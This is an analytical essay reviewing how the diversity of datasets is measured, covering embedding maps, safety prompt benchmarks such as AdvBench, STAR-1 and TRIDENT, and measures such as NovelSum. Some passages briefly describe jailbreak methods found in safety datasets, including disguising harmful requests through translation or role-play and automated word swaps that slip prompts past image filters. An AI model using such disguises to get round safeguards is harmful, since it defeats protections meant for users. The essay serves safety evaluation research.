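Chari and Pachter (2023) trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant and reported that it preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* (Lause, Berens and Kobak, 2024) reproduced the numbers but argued that distances are the wrong thing to check. It instead tested how well a cell's type could be predicted from its ten nearest neighbours on the map. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time with t-SNE and UMAP, but less than 62% of the time with the elephant or PCA. Under 40% of the neighbours on the t-SNE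 and UMAP maps were also neighbours in the original data, but they tended to be cells of the same type. The types came from earlier clustering, which could have favoured t-SNE and UMAP, so Lause and colleagues repeated the comparison on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

I find the reply convincing about arbitrariness, but it doesn't rescue claims about coverage.

 

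Both sides agree that the maps distort distances and that nobody should base further calculations on them. Lause and colleagues found much higher silhouette scores on the maps than in the full data. They see this as an advantage of the maps, because noise in the full data can obscure the distances between real cell types. But it also means a silhouette score from a map doesn't measure how separate the groups are in the full data.

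*Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* (2024) presented 245,388 human genomes, in a dataset whose creators emphasized its diversity. The paper's UMAP figure showed racial groups as distinct clusters, and geneticists warned that readers could take it as support for racist beliefs, as Kozlov (2024) reported in *‘All of Us’ genetics chart stirs unease over controversial depiction of race*. The geneticist Ewan Birney called the distinctness "an artefact/feature of UMAP", in a comment quoted in the blog post *Genetic drivers of heterogeneity* (2024). A later analysis of the programme's data found gradients that cut across racial categories, with most of the variation inside groups, according to Live Science's *People's racial and ethnic identities don't reflect their genetic ancestry*. The claim of diversity did not depend on the map, because it rested on a count of participants, 77%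 of whom came from communities that biomedical research had historically under-represented.

### Five safety benchmarks on one map

In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) used a map to compare five collections of safety prompts: Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails, AILuminate, WildGuardMix and one from the company Gretel. They calculated that they needed 1,635 prompts from each. They tried two embedding models, two distance formulas, and both t-SNE and UMAP at different settings, looking for a high silhouette score and a short computing time. The best combination was MiniLM, a small embedding model, with straight-line distance and UMAP, which had a silhouette score of 0.470.

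The k-means algorithm divided the prompts into six clusters, and GPT-4 named each cluster based on four of its prompts. WildGuardMix was prominent in the self-harm cluster and Gretel's collection in the privacy cluster. Bennion and colleagues took this as evidence of "critical semantic gaps" across the benchmarks and recommended that AI teams use the method to find neglected harms before deployment.

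They don't say whether they scored the clusters before or after projection, but the details suggest after. They reduced the embeddings to two dimensions "for optimal clustering capture", wrote the distance formula for two coordinates, and compared the projection methods by the silhouette scores they produced. They give no score for the full embeddings. The 0.470 therefore probably measures how well the clusters separate on the two-dimensional map. UMAP pulls neighboring points together and pushes others apart, which can raise the score well above what the full embeddings would get. Choosing among many combinations partly by their scores raises it further.

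A silhouette score of 0.470 is also not high for a two-dimensional map. Dots scattered evenly over a rectangle have no clusters, but dividing the rectangle into six equal squares and treating each as a cluster gives a score of about 0.4. K-means would readily make such divisions, because it always returns as many clusters as the analyst requests. umap-learn's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls k-means "a poor choice" for UMAP maps, because the clusters on them need not be round, and recommends a different algorithm.

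Prompt length causes a separate problem. The median prompt had between 55 and 136 characters in Aegis, BeaverTails and AILuminate, but more than 700 in WildGuardMix and Gretel's collection, the two benchmarks with the distinctive clusters. A long prompt usually has a story, a format and several subjects, all of which affect its embedding, so the map may partly separate long scenarios from short questions. Length can't explain all of the separation, since the two collections with long prompts also differ from each other. Bennion and colleagues mention length as a possible confounder but did not repeat the analysis on prompts of similar length.

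Even perfectly separate clusters would not establish a coverage gap, because the silhouette score measures separation and does not compare the data with a target. To support the claim, the researchers could have fixed a list of harms in advance and had people label a random sample from each benchmark without knowing its source, which requires no embedding. If none of 1,635 randomly drawn prompts concerned suicide, the share in the whole benchmark would probably be below 0.2%. Several of the benchmarks also have their own harm categories (14 in BeaverTails and 12 in AILuminate), which the researchers could have compared quickly.

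To show that the benchmarks differ in subject and not just in form, the researchers could have measured distances in the full embedding space between prompts of equal length, or between one-sentence summaries of all prompts. The map and its score are weak evidence that Gretel focuses on privacy, though that conclusion may well be right.

### What maps are good for

A map helps a developer quickly decide which items to read. t-SNE and UMAP are both designed to keep close neighbours together, so a tight cluster often turns out to be one template with different nouns. A single dot labelled "harmless" among fifty labelled "fraud" is a good candidate for a labelling error. An unexpected cluster may be a subject missing from the developer's categories, or a batch of prompts in another language. The developer can check each suspicion by reading the items, so a distorted map wastes only a little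 time.

A map without visible clumps doesn't prove that a dataset is free of duplicates, because the map loses most exact neighbours and can put two near-identical prompts in different places. To rule out duplicates, a developer has to search the full embedding space.

### Checks before drawing a conclusion

Redrawing the map with different random starts and settings catches only some errors. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that on some datasets the clusters change from run to run, while on others the map is extremely stable even though it reflects noise. It also helps to shuffle each embedding dimension separately across all items, which destroys the relationships between dimensions, and then redraw the map. If the shuffled data also form islands, the islands in the original map are weak evidence of real clusters. *t-viSNE* (Chatzimparmpas,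 Martins and Kerren, 2020), which presents a tool for inspecting maps, lists clusters in random input among the known pitfalls of t-SNE.

If the items have labels, one can test the neighbour network before drawing a map. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) computes two scores for the network. Precision is the share of an item's link weight that goes to items with the same label, and recall is the share of same-label items that the item is linked to. If the network doesn't reflect the labels, a map based on it can't be expected to either. If the network does reflect them but the map shows no clusters, the drawing step caused the problem. For local problems, the software by Sankaran and colleagues draws an ellipse at each dot to show how much the map stretches distances there, and flags neighbourhoods that the map has split.

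The remaining checks depend on what the reader wants to infer.

| Impression from the map | Check to run |
|---|---|
| A large area means varied content | Remove near-duplicates, then compute a diversity score for that region from the full embeddings |
| A gap between groups means they differ greatly | Compare distances within and between the groups in the full space, using prompts of similar length |
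| Two datasets overlap, or don't | For each item, find the share of its nearest neighbours in the full space that come from the other dataset; two equally large, fully mixed datasets give about 50% |
| No dot stands apart, so there are no unusual items | List the items with the greatest distance to their nearest neighbours in the full space |
| Blank space means a missing subject | Search the dataset for each entry on a list of risks and read the closest matches |

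The full embedding space can also mislead, because it depends on the embedding model and noise can hide real differences. When a check and the map give conflicting results, a developer should read a random sample of the items concerned.

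## How diverse are the safety datasets in use?

AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests, is a standard test of whether a language model refuses to help with wrongdoing. Measurements show that many of the requests are nearly identical, although *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as "520 distinct harmful behaviors" with a "diverse distribution".

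### Repetition in AdvBench and HarmBench

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared every pair of requests within AdvBench and within HarmBench, another common test set. They counted a request as unique if its similarity to every other request was below a threshold, which they varied from 0.7 to 0.99. Nobody has established which threshold marks a duplicate, so for comparison they repeated the calculation on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, after reducing it to the size of each safety dataset.

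| Dataset | Unique items at a threshold of 0.85 | Threshold at which 85% are unique |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11% | 0.99 |
| GSM8K, cut to AdvBench's size | 94% | 0.85 |
| HarmBench | 84% | 0.90 |
| GSM8K, cut to HarmBench's size | 96.5% | 0.80 |

Even at a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's requests were nearly identical to another request in the dataset, and at 0.99 more than 11% were. HarmBench is far less repetitive.

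The mathematics problems are an imperfect comparison because they usually run to several sentences, with their own characters and quantities, while AdvBench's requests are single short commands. Some of the gap at 0.85 may therefore come from format, which is much less likely to explain the matches at 0.95 and above. The percentages also don't show how many different requests AdvBench contains. If the 45% (about 234 requests) consist of pairs, deleting one of each pair leaves about 403 requests. If they all belong to one large group, deleting all but one leaves about 287.

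Golchin and Wetter also listed the 40 most frequent words and phrases in the two datasets combined. Openly criminal language such as "steal", "commit identity theft" and "without getting caught" dominates the list. They argue that real attackers rarely write this way because such phrases make a refusal more likely.

In their view, the repetition makes models look safer than they are. That is true if a model handles the repeated requests well, but a model that fails on them would look less safe than it is. Either way, the score is less precise than it would be with 520 independent requests.

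Golchin and Wetter did not analyze topic coverage because they think most dataset creators handle it well. However, a practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) found AdvBench repetitive in its risk categories as well as its phrasing.

### STAR-1: from 529,816 requests to 1,000

Developers often assemble new safety datasets from old ones. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built *STAR-1* this way to train reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They list diversity first among their three design principles, and they started with 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources.

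The 18 sources are less varied than their number suggests. Two of them, WildJailbreak and BeaverTails, supplied about 84% of the instructions. Based on the listed sizes, the Hill number of order 1 is about 3.5, so the collection was about as diverse as one with three or four equally large sources. The sources also overlap. Five draw directly on a set of attacks that Anthropic published in 2022, and a sixth draws on one of those five. Two sources, one of them among those five, took requests from AdvBench.

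Wang and colleagues removed duplicates in three passes. The first checked for shared runs of five to eight words. The second compared word frequencies, giving more weight to rarer words, with a similarity threshold of 0.6. The third compared embeddings from the small model MiniLM, with a threshold of 0.7. Only 40,961 instructions, or about 8%, remained.

GPT-4o then sorted the instructions into eight categories: hate and harassment, sexual content, violence, self-harm, crime, misinformation, privacy, and intellectual property. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a chain of reasoning and an answer for each instruction, based on a written policy for its category. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, relevance to the policy, and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples received full marks on all three.

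To get from 2,368 to 1,000 without losing the small categories, Wang and colleagues gave each example $x$ a discard score:

$$P_{\text{discard}}(x) = \begin{cases} p_s(x)\,p_c(x) & \text{if both shares are at least average} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_s$ is the share of the current dataset that comes from the example's source, and $p_c$ is the share in its category. An example whose source supplies 30% of the data and whose category holds 25% scores 0.075. An example whose category is smaller than average scores 0 and is kept for that round. The procedure deletes the example with the highest score and repeats until 1,000 remain. The result is more balanced than the 40,961 instructions, but not uniform, because some categories had few examples with full marks.

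This rule balances only the labels. The 100 examples in a category could still describe 100 situations or five, so variety within categories depends on the earlier removal of duplicates.

After training on STAR-1, five models gave safe answers to 94% of test prompts on average, up from 54%. For the two smallest models, training on its 1,000 examples raised the rate of safe answers about 21 percentage points higher than training on all 40,000 examples from SafeChain, an older dataset. Wang and colleagues credit the policy-based reasoning and the strict scoring, both of which they tested. They didn't train a model on an unbalanced set of 1,000 examples from the same 2,368, so we don't know whether the balancing helped.

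### TRIDENT: wording, intent and attack type

In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured how diverse six earlier safety datasets were in wording, malicious intent and the tactics used to get past a model's safeguards. They concluded that most existing datasets vary mainly in wording. The best of the six matched their new dataset, TRIDENT-CORE, on several word-based measures, but in all six the requests were spread much less evenly across types of malicious intent.

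Diversity of intent was measured by having GPT-4o mini sort the requests into 100 categories and then computing the entropy. The datasets were also classified with two shorter lists of categories from other researchers. Converting the results to Hill numbers of order 1 makes them easier to compare across the three lists.

| Dataset | List of 100 | List of 8 | List of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 47 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
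| HH-RLHF | 46 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| WildJailbreak | 45 | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| SafeRLHF | 38 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| AART | 37 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| AttaQ | 34 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| TRIDENT-CORE | 74 | 7.7 | 6.5 |

TRIDENT-CORE ranks first on all three lists of categories. The list of 100 favours it because Wu and colleagues derived those categories from the same 14 hazard areas they had used to generate the data, so its lead on the other two lists is better evidence of its diversity. The ranking of the six older datasets depends heavily on the list. WildChat, which consists of real conversations with ChatGPT, ranks first among them on the longest list and fourth on the list of eight.

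The claim about wording fits the tactics data less well. Wu and colleagues report the share of requests that use each of the ten most common tactics. These shares add up to about 2.8 tactics per request in WildJailbreak, 2.6 in their own TRIDENT-EDGE, and between 0.9 and 1.8 in the other five datasets.

TRIDENT-CORE has 26,311 examples. A language model without safeguards generated scenarios for each hazard area and characters who might appear in them, then wrote requests in each character's voice. A safety classifier discarded requests it labeled harmless, and a filter removed those that shared too many phrases with earlier ones. GPT-4o mini wrote the safe answers. The 18,773 examples in TRIDENT-EDGE disguise the same kinds of request using six general methods, including translation and role-play.

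Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on TRIDENT-EDGE and each of the six older datasets, using 3,000 examples from each. GPT-4o mini rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. Compared with the best older dataset, WildJailbreak, TRIDENT-EDGE lowered the average rating by about 14% and the share of answers rated 5 by 20%, both in relative terms. The reductions did not occur on every test. On StrongREJECT, 9% of the TRIDENT-EDGE model's answers were rated 5, compared with 7% for the WildJailbreak model.

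Further experiments with TRIDENT-CORE varied one dimension of diversity at a time. On HarmBench, 13% of answers from a model trained on TRIDENT-CORE received the worst rating, compared with 18% after training on a repetitive subset and 20% after training on a version with simpler wording. A model trained on only two hazard areas did slightly better in those two and worse in the others.

TRIDENT tests the diversity of tactics by comparing TRIDENT-EDGE, which mixes several disguises, with two datasets that each use a single method. On one test, the share of worst answers was 9% with the mixed data and 36% and 49% with the single-method datasets, but only the mixed data contained the disguise used in that test. A second test is more convincing because it used the same disguise as one of the single-method datasets, and the share was still only 3% with the mixed data, compared with 12% for that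 dataset.

### Safety data for image models

*A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) examined eight datasets of prompts for testing or training the safeguards of image generators. Of the 119,561 prompts, about 49% concerned sexual content, and no other type of harm accounted for more than 8%. About a quarter were harmless, and 98.4% were in English.

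Most of the sexual content comes from one source, a set of 55,993 captions for explicit images that makes up 47% of the pool. Leaving it out would make the pool much more balanced. The captions also contain the meaningless word "araffe" nearly 3,000 times, probably an error by the model that wrote them.

Word-based and embedding-based measures ranked the datasets very differently. MMA Diffusion, a set of 812 prompts, had by far the highest n-gram diversity, with 99.7% of its three-word sequences distinct, but its average distance between embeddings was the second lowest of the eight datasets. Its creators used a program to swap words until the prompts got past filters, which produces unusual strings of words with much the same meaning. CoPro, with 46,072 prompts, had the highest average distance but the second-lowest diversity of two-word sequences. Size explains part of this, because n-gram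 scores tend to fall as a dataset grows.

Readers may learn little from a published diversity score, as a newer project shows. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents VLSafetyBencher, a system that builds tests for models that read both images and text. The paper reports a diversity score of 83.10 for the system's 4,000 items, against 77.66 to 82.98 for five other benchmarks. It describes this as "richer diversity", though the lead over the closest benchmark is 0.12 points. Leaving out the step that removes duplicates raised the score to 83.14, and leaving out the step that selects items partly for diversity lowered it only to 82.76.

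The formula helps explain this. It averages two quantities for each item: how much the item raises the entropy of the categories, and its cosine distance from the closest item already chosen. The entropy gains add up to the final entropy, which is at most 1 on the scale used, so their average over 4,000 items is at most 0.00025. Category balance therefore has almost no effect on the score. For the score to reach 0.83, the average distance would have to be about 1.66 out of a maximum of 2, which is impossible for thousands of items. The published figure must include further rescaling.

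### Auditing one dataset

AART is a set of about 3,000 requests that a language model generated by combining elements of different risks. An audit of AART could use WildJailbreak as the reference. The auditor should finalize the list of types before looking at any results. One example is the list of eight in the table above (crime, privacy, health, hate speech, extremism, bad advice, ethics and cybersecurity).

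The next step is to count the requests of each type. Wu and colleagues found all eight types in AART, but 81% of its requests were about crime and only 0.12% were about ethics, which would be about four requests out of 3,000. Someone should also check a sample of the labels in every category by hand. When Bavalatti and colleagues did this for their own automatic labels, 96% were right for sexual content but only 39% for violations of fundamental rights.

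Then the auditor removes near-duplicates, at several thresholds, and reports how many requests remain at each. This can change the balance as well as the size. If half of AART's crime requests turned out to be copies and no others did, its Hill number of order 1 would rise from 2.2 to 3.2. The auditor should therefore count the types again before drawing up a diversity profile. Without any removal, the profiles are:

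| Order | AART | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| Infinity | 1.2 | 3.4 |

Some measures, such as the number of distinct requests or the Vendi Score, depend on dataset size. For these, the auditor draws random subsets of WildJailbreak the same size as AART and averages the results, much as ecologists do in rarefaction. The reference dataset should also resemble the audited one in length and format. The comparison between AdvBench and school mathematics was weak because the two differed in these respects.

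Finally, the auditor repeats every embedding-based step with a second embedding model. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares Vendi Scores only when they come from the same embedding model. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) recomputes its scores with five models, and its main conclusions do not change. The precaution also matters for safety data, which neither paper covers. STAR-1's deduplication, the image review and the five-benchmark UMAP comparison all used MiniLM. If an auditor also scored STAR-1 with MiniLM, the dataset would look diverse partly because its creators had already used MiniLM to find and delete similar examples.

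### What a category list can't reveal

An audit can find gaps only in the categories on its list. The list of seven that Wu and colleagues borrowed covers bullying, discrimination, hate, sexual content, profanity, self-harm and violence, but not fraud or hacking. Under that list, 86% of AART counts as "violence", while 81% counts as crime under the list of eight. The classifier probably put thefts and scams under violence because no other category fit better.

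How a study handles requests that fit no category matters for the same reason. Wang and colleagues let GPT-4o label requests "Other" and then dropped them, on the grounds that they were harmless or disputed. Some may have been harmful in ways their eight categories don't describe. Bavalatti and colleagues kept a category for harms that fit nowhere else, and it held about 6.6% of their prompts. Reading the prompts in such a category is one of the easiest ways to find out which harms a list is missing.

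In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) looked for missing categories more systematically when they built ViSUv2, a dataset of 195,000 sets of paired images and captions. They started with 20 categories from an earlier dataset and 578 harmful concepts from CoPro. They grouped the concepts into 30 clusters by their embeddings, then turned the eight clusters furthest from the existing categories into new ones, for a total of 28. The new categories included extremist ideologies and body shaming, which the old list lacked, but also "substance abuse", which overlaps with the existing "drug use". The method also could not find harms that were absent from CoPro's concepts.

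*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* found that practitioners who reused datasets rarely challenged the definitions of harm that came with them. An auditor should therefore use at least one list of harms that doesn't come from the dataset or related datasets, such as a register of reported incidents or a threat assessment by specialists in the relevant field.

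## Which measures predict how well an instruction-tuned model performs?

Instruction tuning trains a base model, which only continues text, on requests paired with good answers so that it becomes an assistant that does what users ask. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (Yang, Nan and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 existing diversity measures with the performance of models trained this way. It then proposed a new measure, NovelSum, which correlated with performance at 0.97 on one base model and 0.90 on another.

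### The NovelSum experiment

Yang and colleagues pooled about 396,000 examples from three public collections, WizardLM, ShareGPT and UltraChat. They built training sets of 10,000 examples each and applied no quality filter, so that the sets would differ mainly in how their examples were selected. Several of the selection methods directly favour one of the measures being tested.

| Selection method | How it picks examples | Measure it favours |
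|---|---|---|
| Random | Draws from the whole pool | None |
| K-means | Takes equal numbers from each cluster | Cluster entropy |
| QDIT | Adds whichever example most improves facility location | Facility location |
| K-Center-Greedy | Adds the example farthest from those already chosen | Nearest-neighbour distance |
| Repr Filter | Adds random examples that are different enough from those already chosen | Nearest-neighbour distance |
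| Farthest | Takes the examples with the greatest total distance to all others | Average distance |
| Duplicate | Repeats between 1 and 5,000 examples until there are 10,000 | None |

They also drew random sets from single collections, including two from outside the pool, Alpaca and Dolly.

They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on every set and tested the resulting models on MT-bench, which uses multi-turn conversations, and AlpacaEval, which uses single requests. GPT-4 graded the answers on both. The performance score is the sum of the two standardized results. A smaller experiment used 25 datasets and a second base model, Qwen-2.5-7B. The table gives the average of the Pearson and Spearman coefficients for each measure.

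| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Cluster entropy | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Radius (typical spread per embedding dimension) | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Cluster inertia (squared distances to cluster centres) | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Average distance, Euclidean | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Vendi Score, order 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Facility location | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Average distance, cosine | 0.76 | 0.51 |
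| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Log-determinant (volume the embeddings span) | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Type-token ratio | -0.27 | -0.30 |
| vocd-D (type-token ratio adjusted for length) | -0.30 | -0.31 |

The two word-based measures failed because good and bad training sets had much the same vocabulary.

### Why the results changed with the base model

Every embedding-based measure predicted performance less accurately with Qwen as the base model, and facility location lost nearly all its predictive power. One reason is that the base model also supplied the embeddings, so changing it altered the diversity scores as well as the trained models.

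The best selection methods changed too. On LLaMA, K-means and K-Center-Greedy were nearly tied for first. On Qwen, K-Center-Greedy came first and Repr Filter second. These two methods choose examples that lie far apart, which leaves crowded parts of the pool thinly covered, so their Qwen datasets ranked near the bottom on facility location.

The mix of datasets also differed. Of the LLaMA datasets, 24 were duplicated sets, and three of those consisted of a single example repeated 10,000 times. The Qwen experiment had ten duplicated sets, each with at least 50 different examples. Most measures rank a set of identical examples as the least diverse, and such extreme points can considerably raise a Pearson coefficient.

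Some of the published scores computed with Qwen embeddings also look wrong. A set of 1,000 random examples repeated ten times has a facility location of 356,000, while 10,000 different random examples have 354,000. Repetition can't improve coverage of the pool, so the second set should have scored higher, as it did with LLaMA embeddings (299,000 against 283,000). The Vendi Scores with Qwen embeddings also look odd, because a random sample from the whole pool scored lower than samples from each of the three collections that make it up. The figures of 0.08 and 0.60 may therefore partly reflect calculation errors.

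### How NovelSum works

NovelSum adds up a "novelty" value for every example in the dataset:

$$\text{NovelSum} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} \left(\frac{1}{r_{ij}}\right)^{\alpha} \sigma_j^{\,\beta}\, d_{ij}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the cosine distance between examples $i$ and $j$, and $r_{ij}$ is the rank of $j$ among the neighbours of $i$, with 1 for the nearest. The density $\sigma_j$ is the reciprocal of the summed distances from $j$ to its ten nearest neighbours in the pool, so it is large when $j$ lies in a crowded region. Yang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.5.

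The first factor gives near neighbours more weight. In a set of 10,000 examples with $\alpha = 1$, the nearest 100 neighbours carry 53% of the total weight. If $\alpha$ is 0, they carry only 1%, so the score depends mostly on the many distant examples and near-duplicates hardly affect it. If $\alpha$ is 2, the single nearest neighbour carries 61%.

The density factor enlarges distances in crowded regions, on the reasoning that two mathematics problems can have similar embeddings and still teach different things. Suppose two mathematics problems are 0.1 apart and two poems are 0.4 apart, and each distance is typical for neighbours in that region. Without the density factor, the distance between the poems counts four times as much as the distance between the problems. With $\beta = 0.5$ it counts twice as much, and with $\beta = 1$ the two distances count equally.

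This could be a drawback for safety data. If requests about nerve agents are rare in the pool, the differences between them count for less than equally large differences between more common requests, such as those about phishing. A developer who used NovelSum to choose data would have less reason to cover the rare category thoroughly.

NovelSum's advantage over older measures depends on both settings. The next table shows its average correlation on LLaMA for different values.

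| $\alpha$ (nearness) | $\beta$ (density) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.81 |

With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both set to 0, the formula reduces to ordinary cosine distance. Most of the improvement comes from the nearness weights, and density scaling without them makes the measure worse. If Yang and colleagues had chosen $\alpha = 2$ or $\beta = 1$, cluster entropy would have predicted performance better than NovelSum. They don't say how they chose the settings, and they report no test on held-out datasets.

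### Does a correlation of 0.97 mean that diversity predicts performance?

Yang and colleagues designed NovelSum after studying the datasets that older measures had scored incorrectly. For example, they noticed that distance-based measures gave overly low scores to the sets chosen by K-means and QDIT, so they added the density factor. They then evaluated NovelSum on the same datasets, where a measure built to fix those errors was bound to do well. A simulation with 150 points in a plane has the same weakness, because the "correct" diversity ranking came from the same analysis. The Qwen result is a fairer test, although those datasets came from the same pool and mostly the same selection methods.

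The number of independent datasets is also smaller than it seems. The paper reports 53 for LLaMA, but the correlations are supposed to exclude NovelSelect, a later method, and without its runs the listed total is only 50. The three QDIT runs used the same 10,000 examples and differed only in the random seed for training. Repeated runs of the other methods produced datasets with different examples but probably similar scores, so the comparison covers roughly a dozen kinds of dataset.

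Heavily duplicated datasets could explain some of the high correlations. Training lasted three epochs, so a model trained on 100 examples with 100 copies of each saw every example 300 times. Its poor performance may be due to memorization, which is of little help in choosing between two reasonable datasets. However, duplicates do not explain NovelSum's result. Yang and colleagues published average performance for nine kinds of dataset without deliberate duplication. Across these nine averages, NovelSum's Pearson correlation with performance is still 0.97 on LLaMA and 0.91 on Qwen. On LLaMA, the correlation falls from 0.86 to 0.67 for facility location and from 0.70 to 0.58 for the Vendi Score, so duplicates may have inflated the results for these two measures.

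Differences between the collections are harder to rule out. Four of the nine averages come from single collections. Two of these, Alpaca and Dolly, are from outside the pool and performed worst on both base models, possibly because their answers are poorer. Yang and colleagues assumed that average quality was similar across collections, but they used only one run from each in case it wasn't. NovelSum could also favour the pool's collections, because it measures density by distance to examples in the pool.

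That leaves five methods that choose from the same pool: random, K-means, QDIT, K-Center-Greedy and Repr Filter. A developer with a fixed pool faces the same choice of method. The Spearman coefficients below use the published averages for these five.

| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| NovelSum | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Vendi Score | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average distance, cosine | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Facility location | 0.1 | -0.9 |

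NovelSum is the only one of these four measures that predicts performance well on both base models. But with only five data points, a measure unrelated to performance would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more by chance about one time in nine. The paper also doesn't report how much results vary between repeated runs, so some of the differences in performance may be noise.

Like Zhao and colleagues, Su and colleagues object that a link with performance doesn't show that a measure captures diversity. This matters most when someone selects data to raise a measure's score, since the score could rise without any improvement in whatever helped the model. In Su and colleagues' own benchmark, which did not include NovelSum, an entropy computed on a graph of the embeddings did best overall.

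### NovelSelect and the random baseline

Yang and colleagues tried this kind of selection with NovelSelect, which starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the example with the highest novelty relative to those already chosen. Averaged over three runs on LLaMA, NovelSelect scored 6.47 out of 10 on MT-bench and 78.1 on AlpacaEval, compared with 6.18 and 75.5 for random selection. The best older methods reached 6.33 and 75.9.

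This is better evidence than the correlations because the researchers changed the data and performance improved. But the NovelSelect data also had the highest average distance, Vendi Score and cluster inertia of all the LLaMA datasets, so the gain isn't evidence for NovelSum in particular. NovelSelect's datasets had lower cluster entropy and facility location than random samples, so covering the pool evenly wasn't necessary for doing well on these benchmarks.

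Random selection is a hard baseline to beat. On LLaMA it beat Repr Filter and came close to QDIT, though on Qwen it was the worst of the five methods. Yang and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, one by Xia and colleagues and one by Diddee and Ippolito, as evidence that selection methods can do worse than random choice. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) found that, on Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, random sampling matched or beat methods that choose examples by difficulty. The paper suggests this is because selecting by difficulty concentrates training on a small part of the task, while a random sample keeps the proportions of the full dataset.

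Some newer methods beat random selection. *H-MSAE* (Cui, Cui and colleagues, 2026) selected 50,000 examples from the 939,000 in Tulu 3, an instruction-tuning collection. The method favors examples with under-represented concepts, gives extra weight to those that a quality model rates highly, and limits how many come from each range of lengths. Qwen3 models of three sizes performed better when trained on the selected data than on a random 50,000 examples or the full collection. The selected data had both the highest diversity and the highest average quality score of all the subsets, so the comparison doesn't show how much diversity contributed.

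A strong result for random selection is less reassuring for safety data, because a random subset can easily miss a rare kind of request, and a general benchmark would be very unlikely to show that it was missing.

### Topics, tags and tokens

Instead of comparing existing selection methods, Li, Li and colleagues, in *From Macro to Micro*, varied diversity deliberately, in a paper for the AAAI 2026 conference. They started with 117,000 instructions and had one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Nemotron, write new answers to all of them, which reduced differences in quality. They then controlled diversity at three levels:

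- **Topics:** clusters of whole texts with similar meanings.
- **Tags:** labels for the parts of a text, such as its subject or intent, of which a text can have several.
- **Tokens:** words or word pieces that occur between 10 and 500 times in the data, which excludes words like "the" as well as rare names and typing errors.

They applied each type of control to the instructions and, separately, to the answers. For each combination they built about seven datasets, ranging from the least to the most diverse that the method allowed, at sizes of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples. They trained Llama-2-7B on each dataset and compared its answers with those of a model trained on 10,000 random examples. A score of 50 means a tie. The table shows the change in score from the least to the most diverse dataset, estimated by fitting a straight line.

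| What varied | 10,000 examples | 20,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of instructions | +2.4 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| Tags of instructions | +4.9 | +3.8 | +2.1 |
| Tokens in instructions | -5.5 | -2.8 | -1.8 |
| Topics of answers | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Tags of answers | +3.6 | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| Tokens in answers | +5.4 | +6.7 | +10.1 |

More varied topics and tags improved performance a little, and a wider range of tokens in the answers improved it most. Li and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning, which teaches the model to produce the answers, not the instructions. A wider range of tokens in the instructions made the model worse. Increasing diversity can therefore help or hurt, depending on which part of the dataset becomes more diverse.

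The sizes of these effects aren't strictly comparable, because the most diverse dataset by topic and the most diverse by token are extremes on different scales. Nemotron also both wrote the training answers and judged the trained models, so it may have favored models whose answers resembled its own. Its verdicts differed from GPT-4 Turbo's in only 8% of cases, which makes this bias less worrying but doesn't rule it out.

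Li and colleagues also checked whether simple measures predicted the scores of models trained on the 10,000-example datasets. The best predictor was the average length of the answers, with a Pearson correlation of 0.73, followed by the entropy of their tokens at 0.58. The average distance between the answers' embeddings had a correlation of -0.44, so models trained on datasets with more widely spread answers tended to score lower. In the NovelSum study, by contrast, average distance had a clearly positive correlation with performance.

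Token diversity still helped when Li and colleagues held answers to about 500 tokens, so its benefit doesn't seem to come only from longer answers having room for more kinds of token. The benefit also appeared with Llama-2-70B and was stronger with Llama-3-8B. But they found no clear benefit when they counted whole words instead of the model's own tokens. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model gains from more varied content, because both counts should reflect that variety.

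Li and colleagues may also have misinterpreted one correlation for the instructions. Self-BLEU, which measures how much texts overlap, correlated with performance at 0.42. They read this as support for diverse instructions, but by their own definition a high Self-BLEU means low diversity. Unless they reversed the sign, more repetitive instructions went with better performance.

### Newer tests and alternatives

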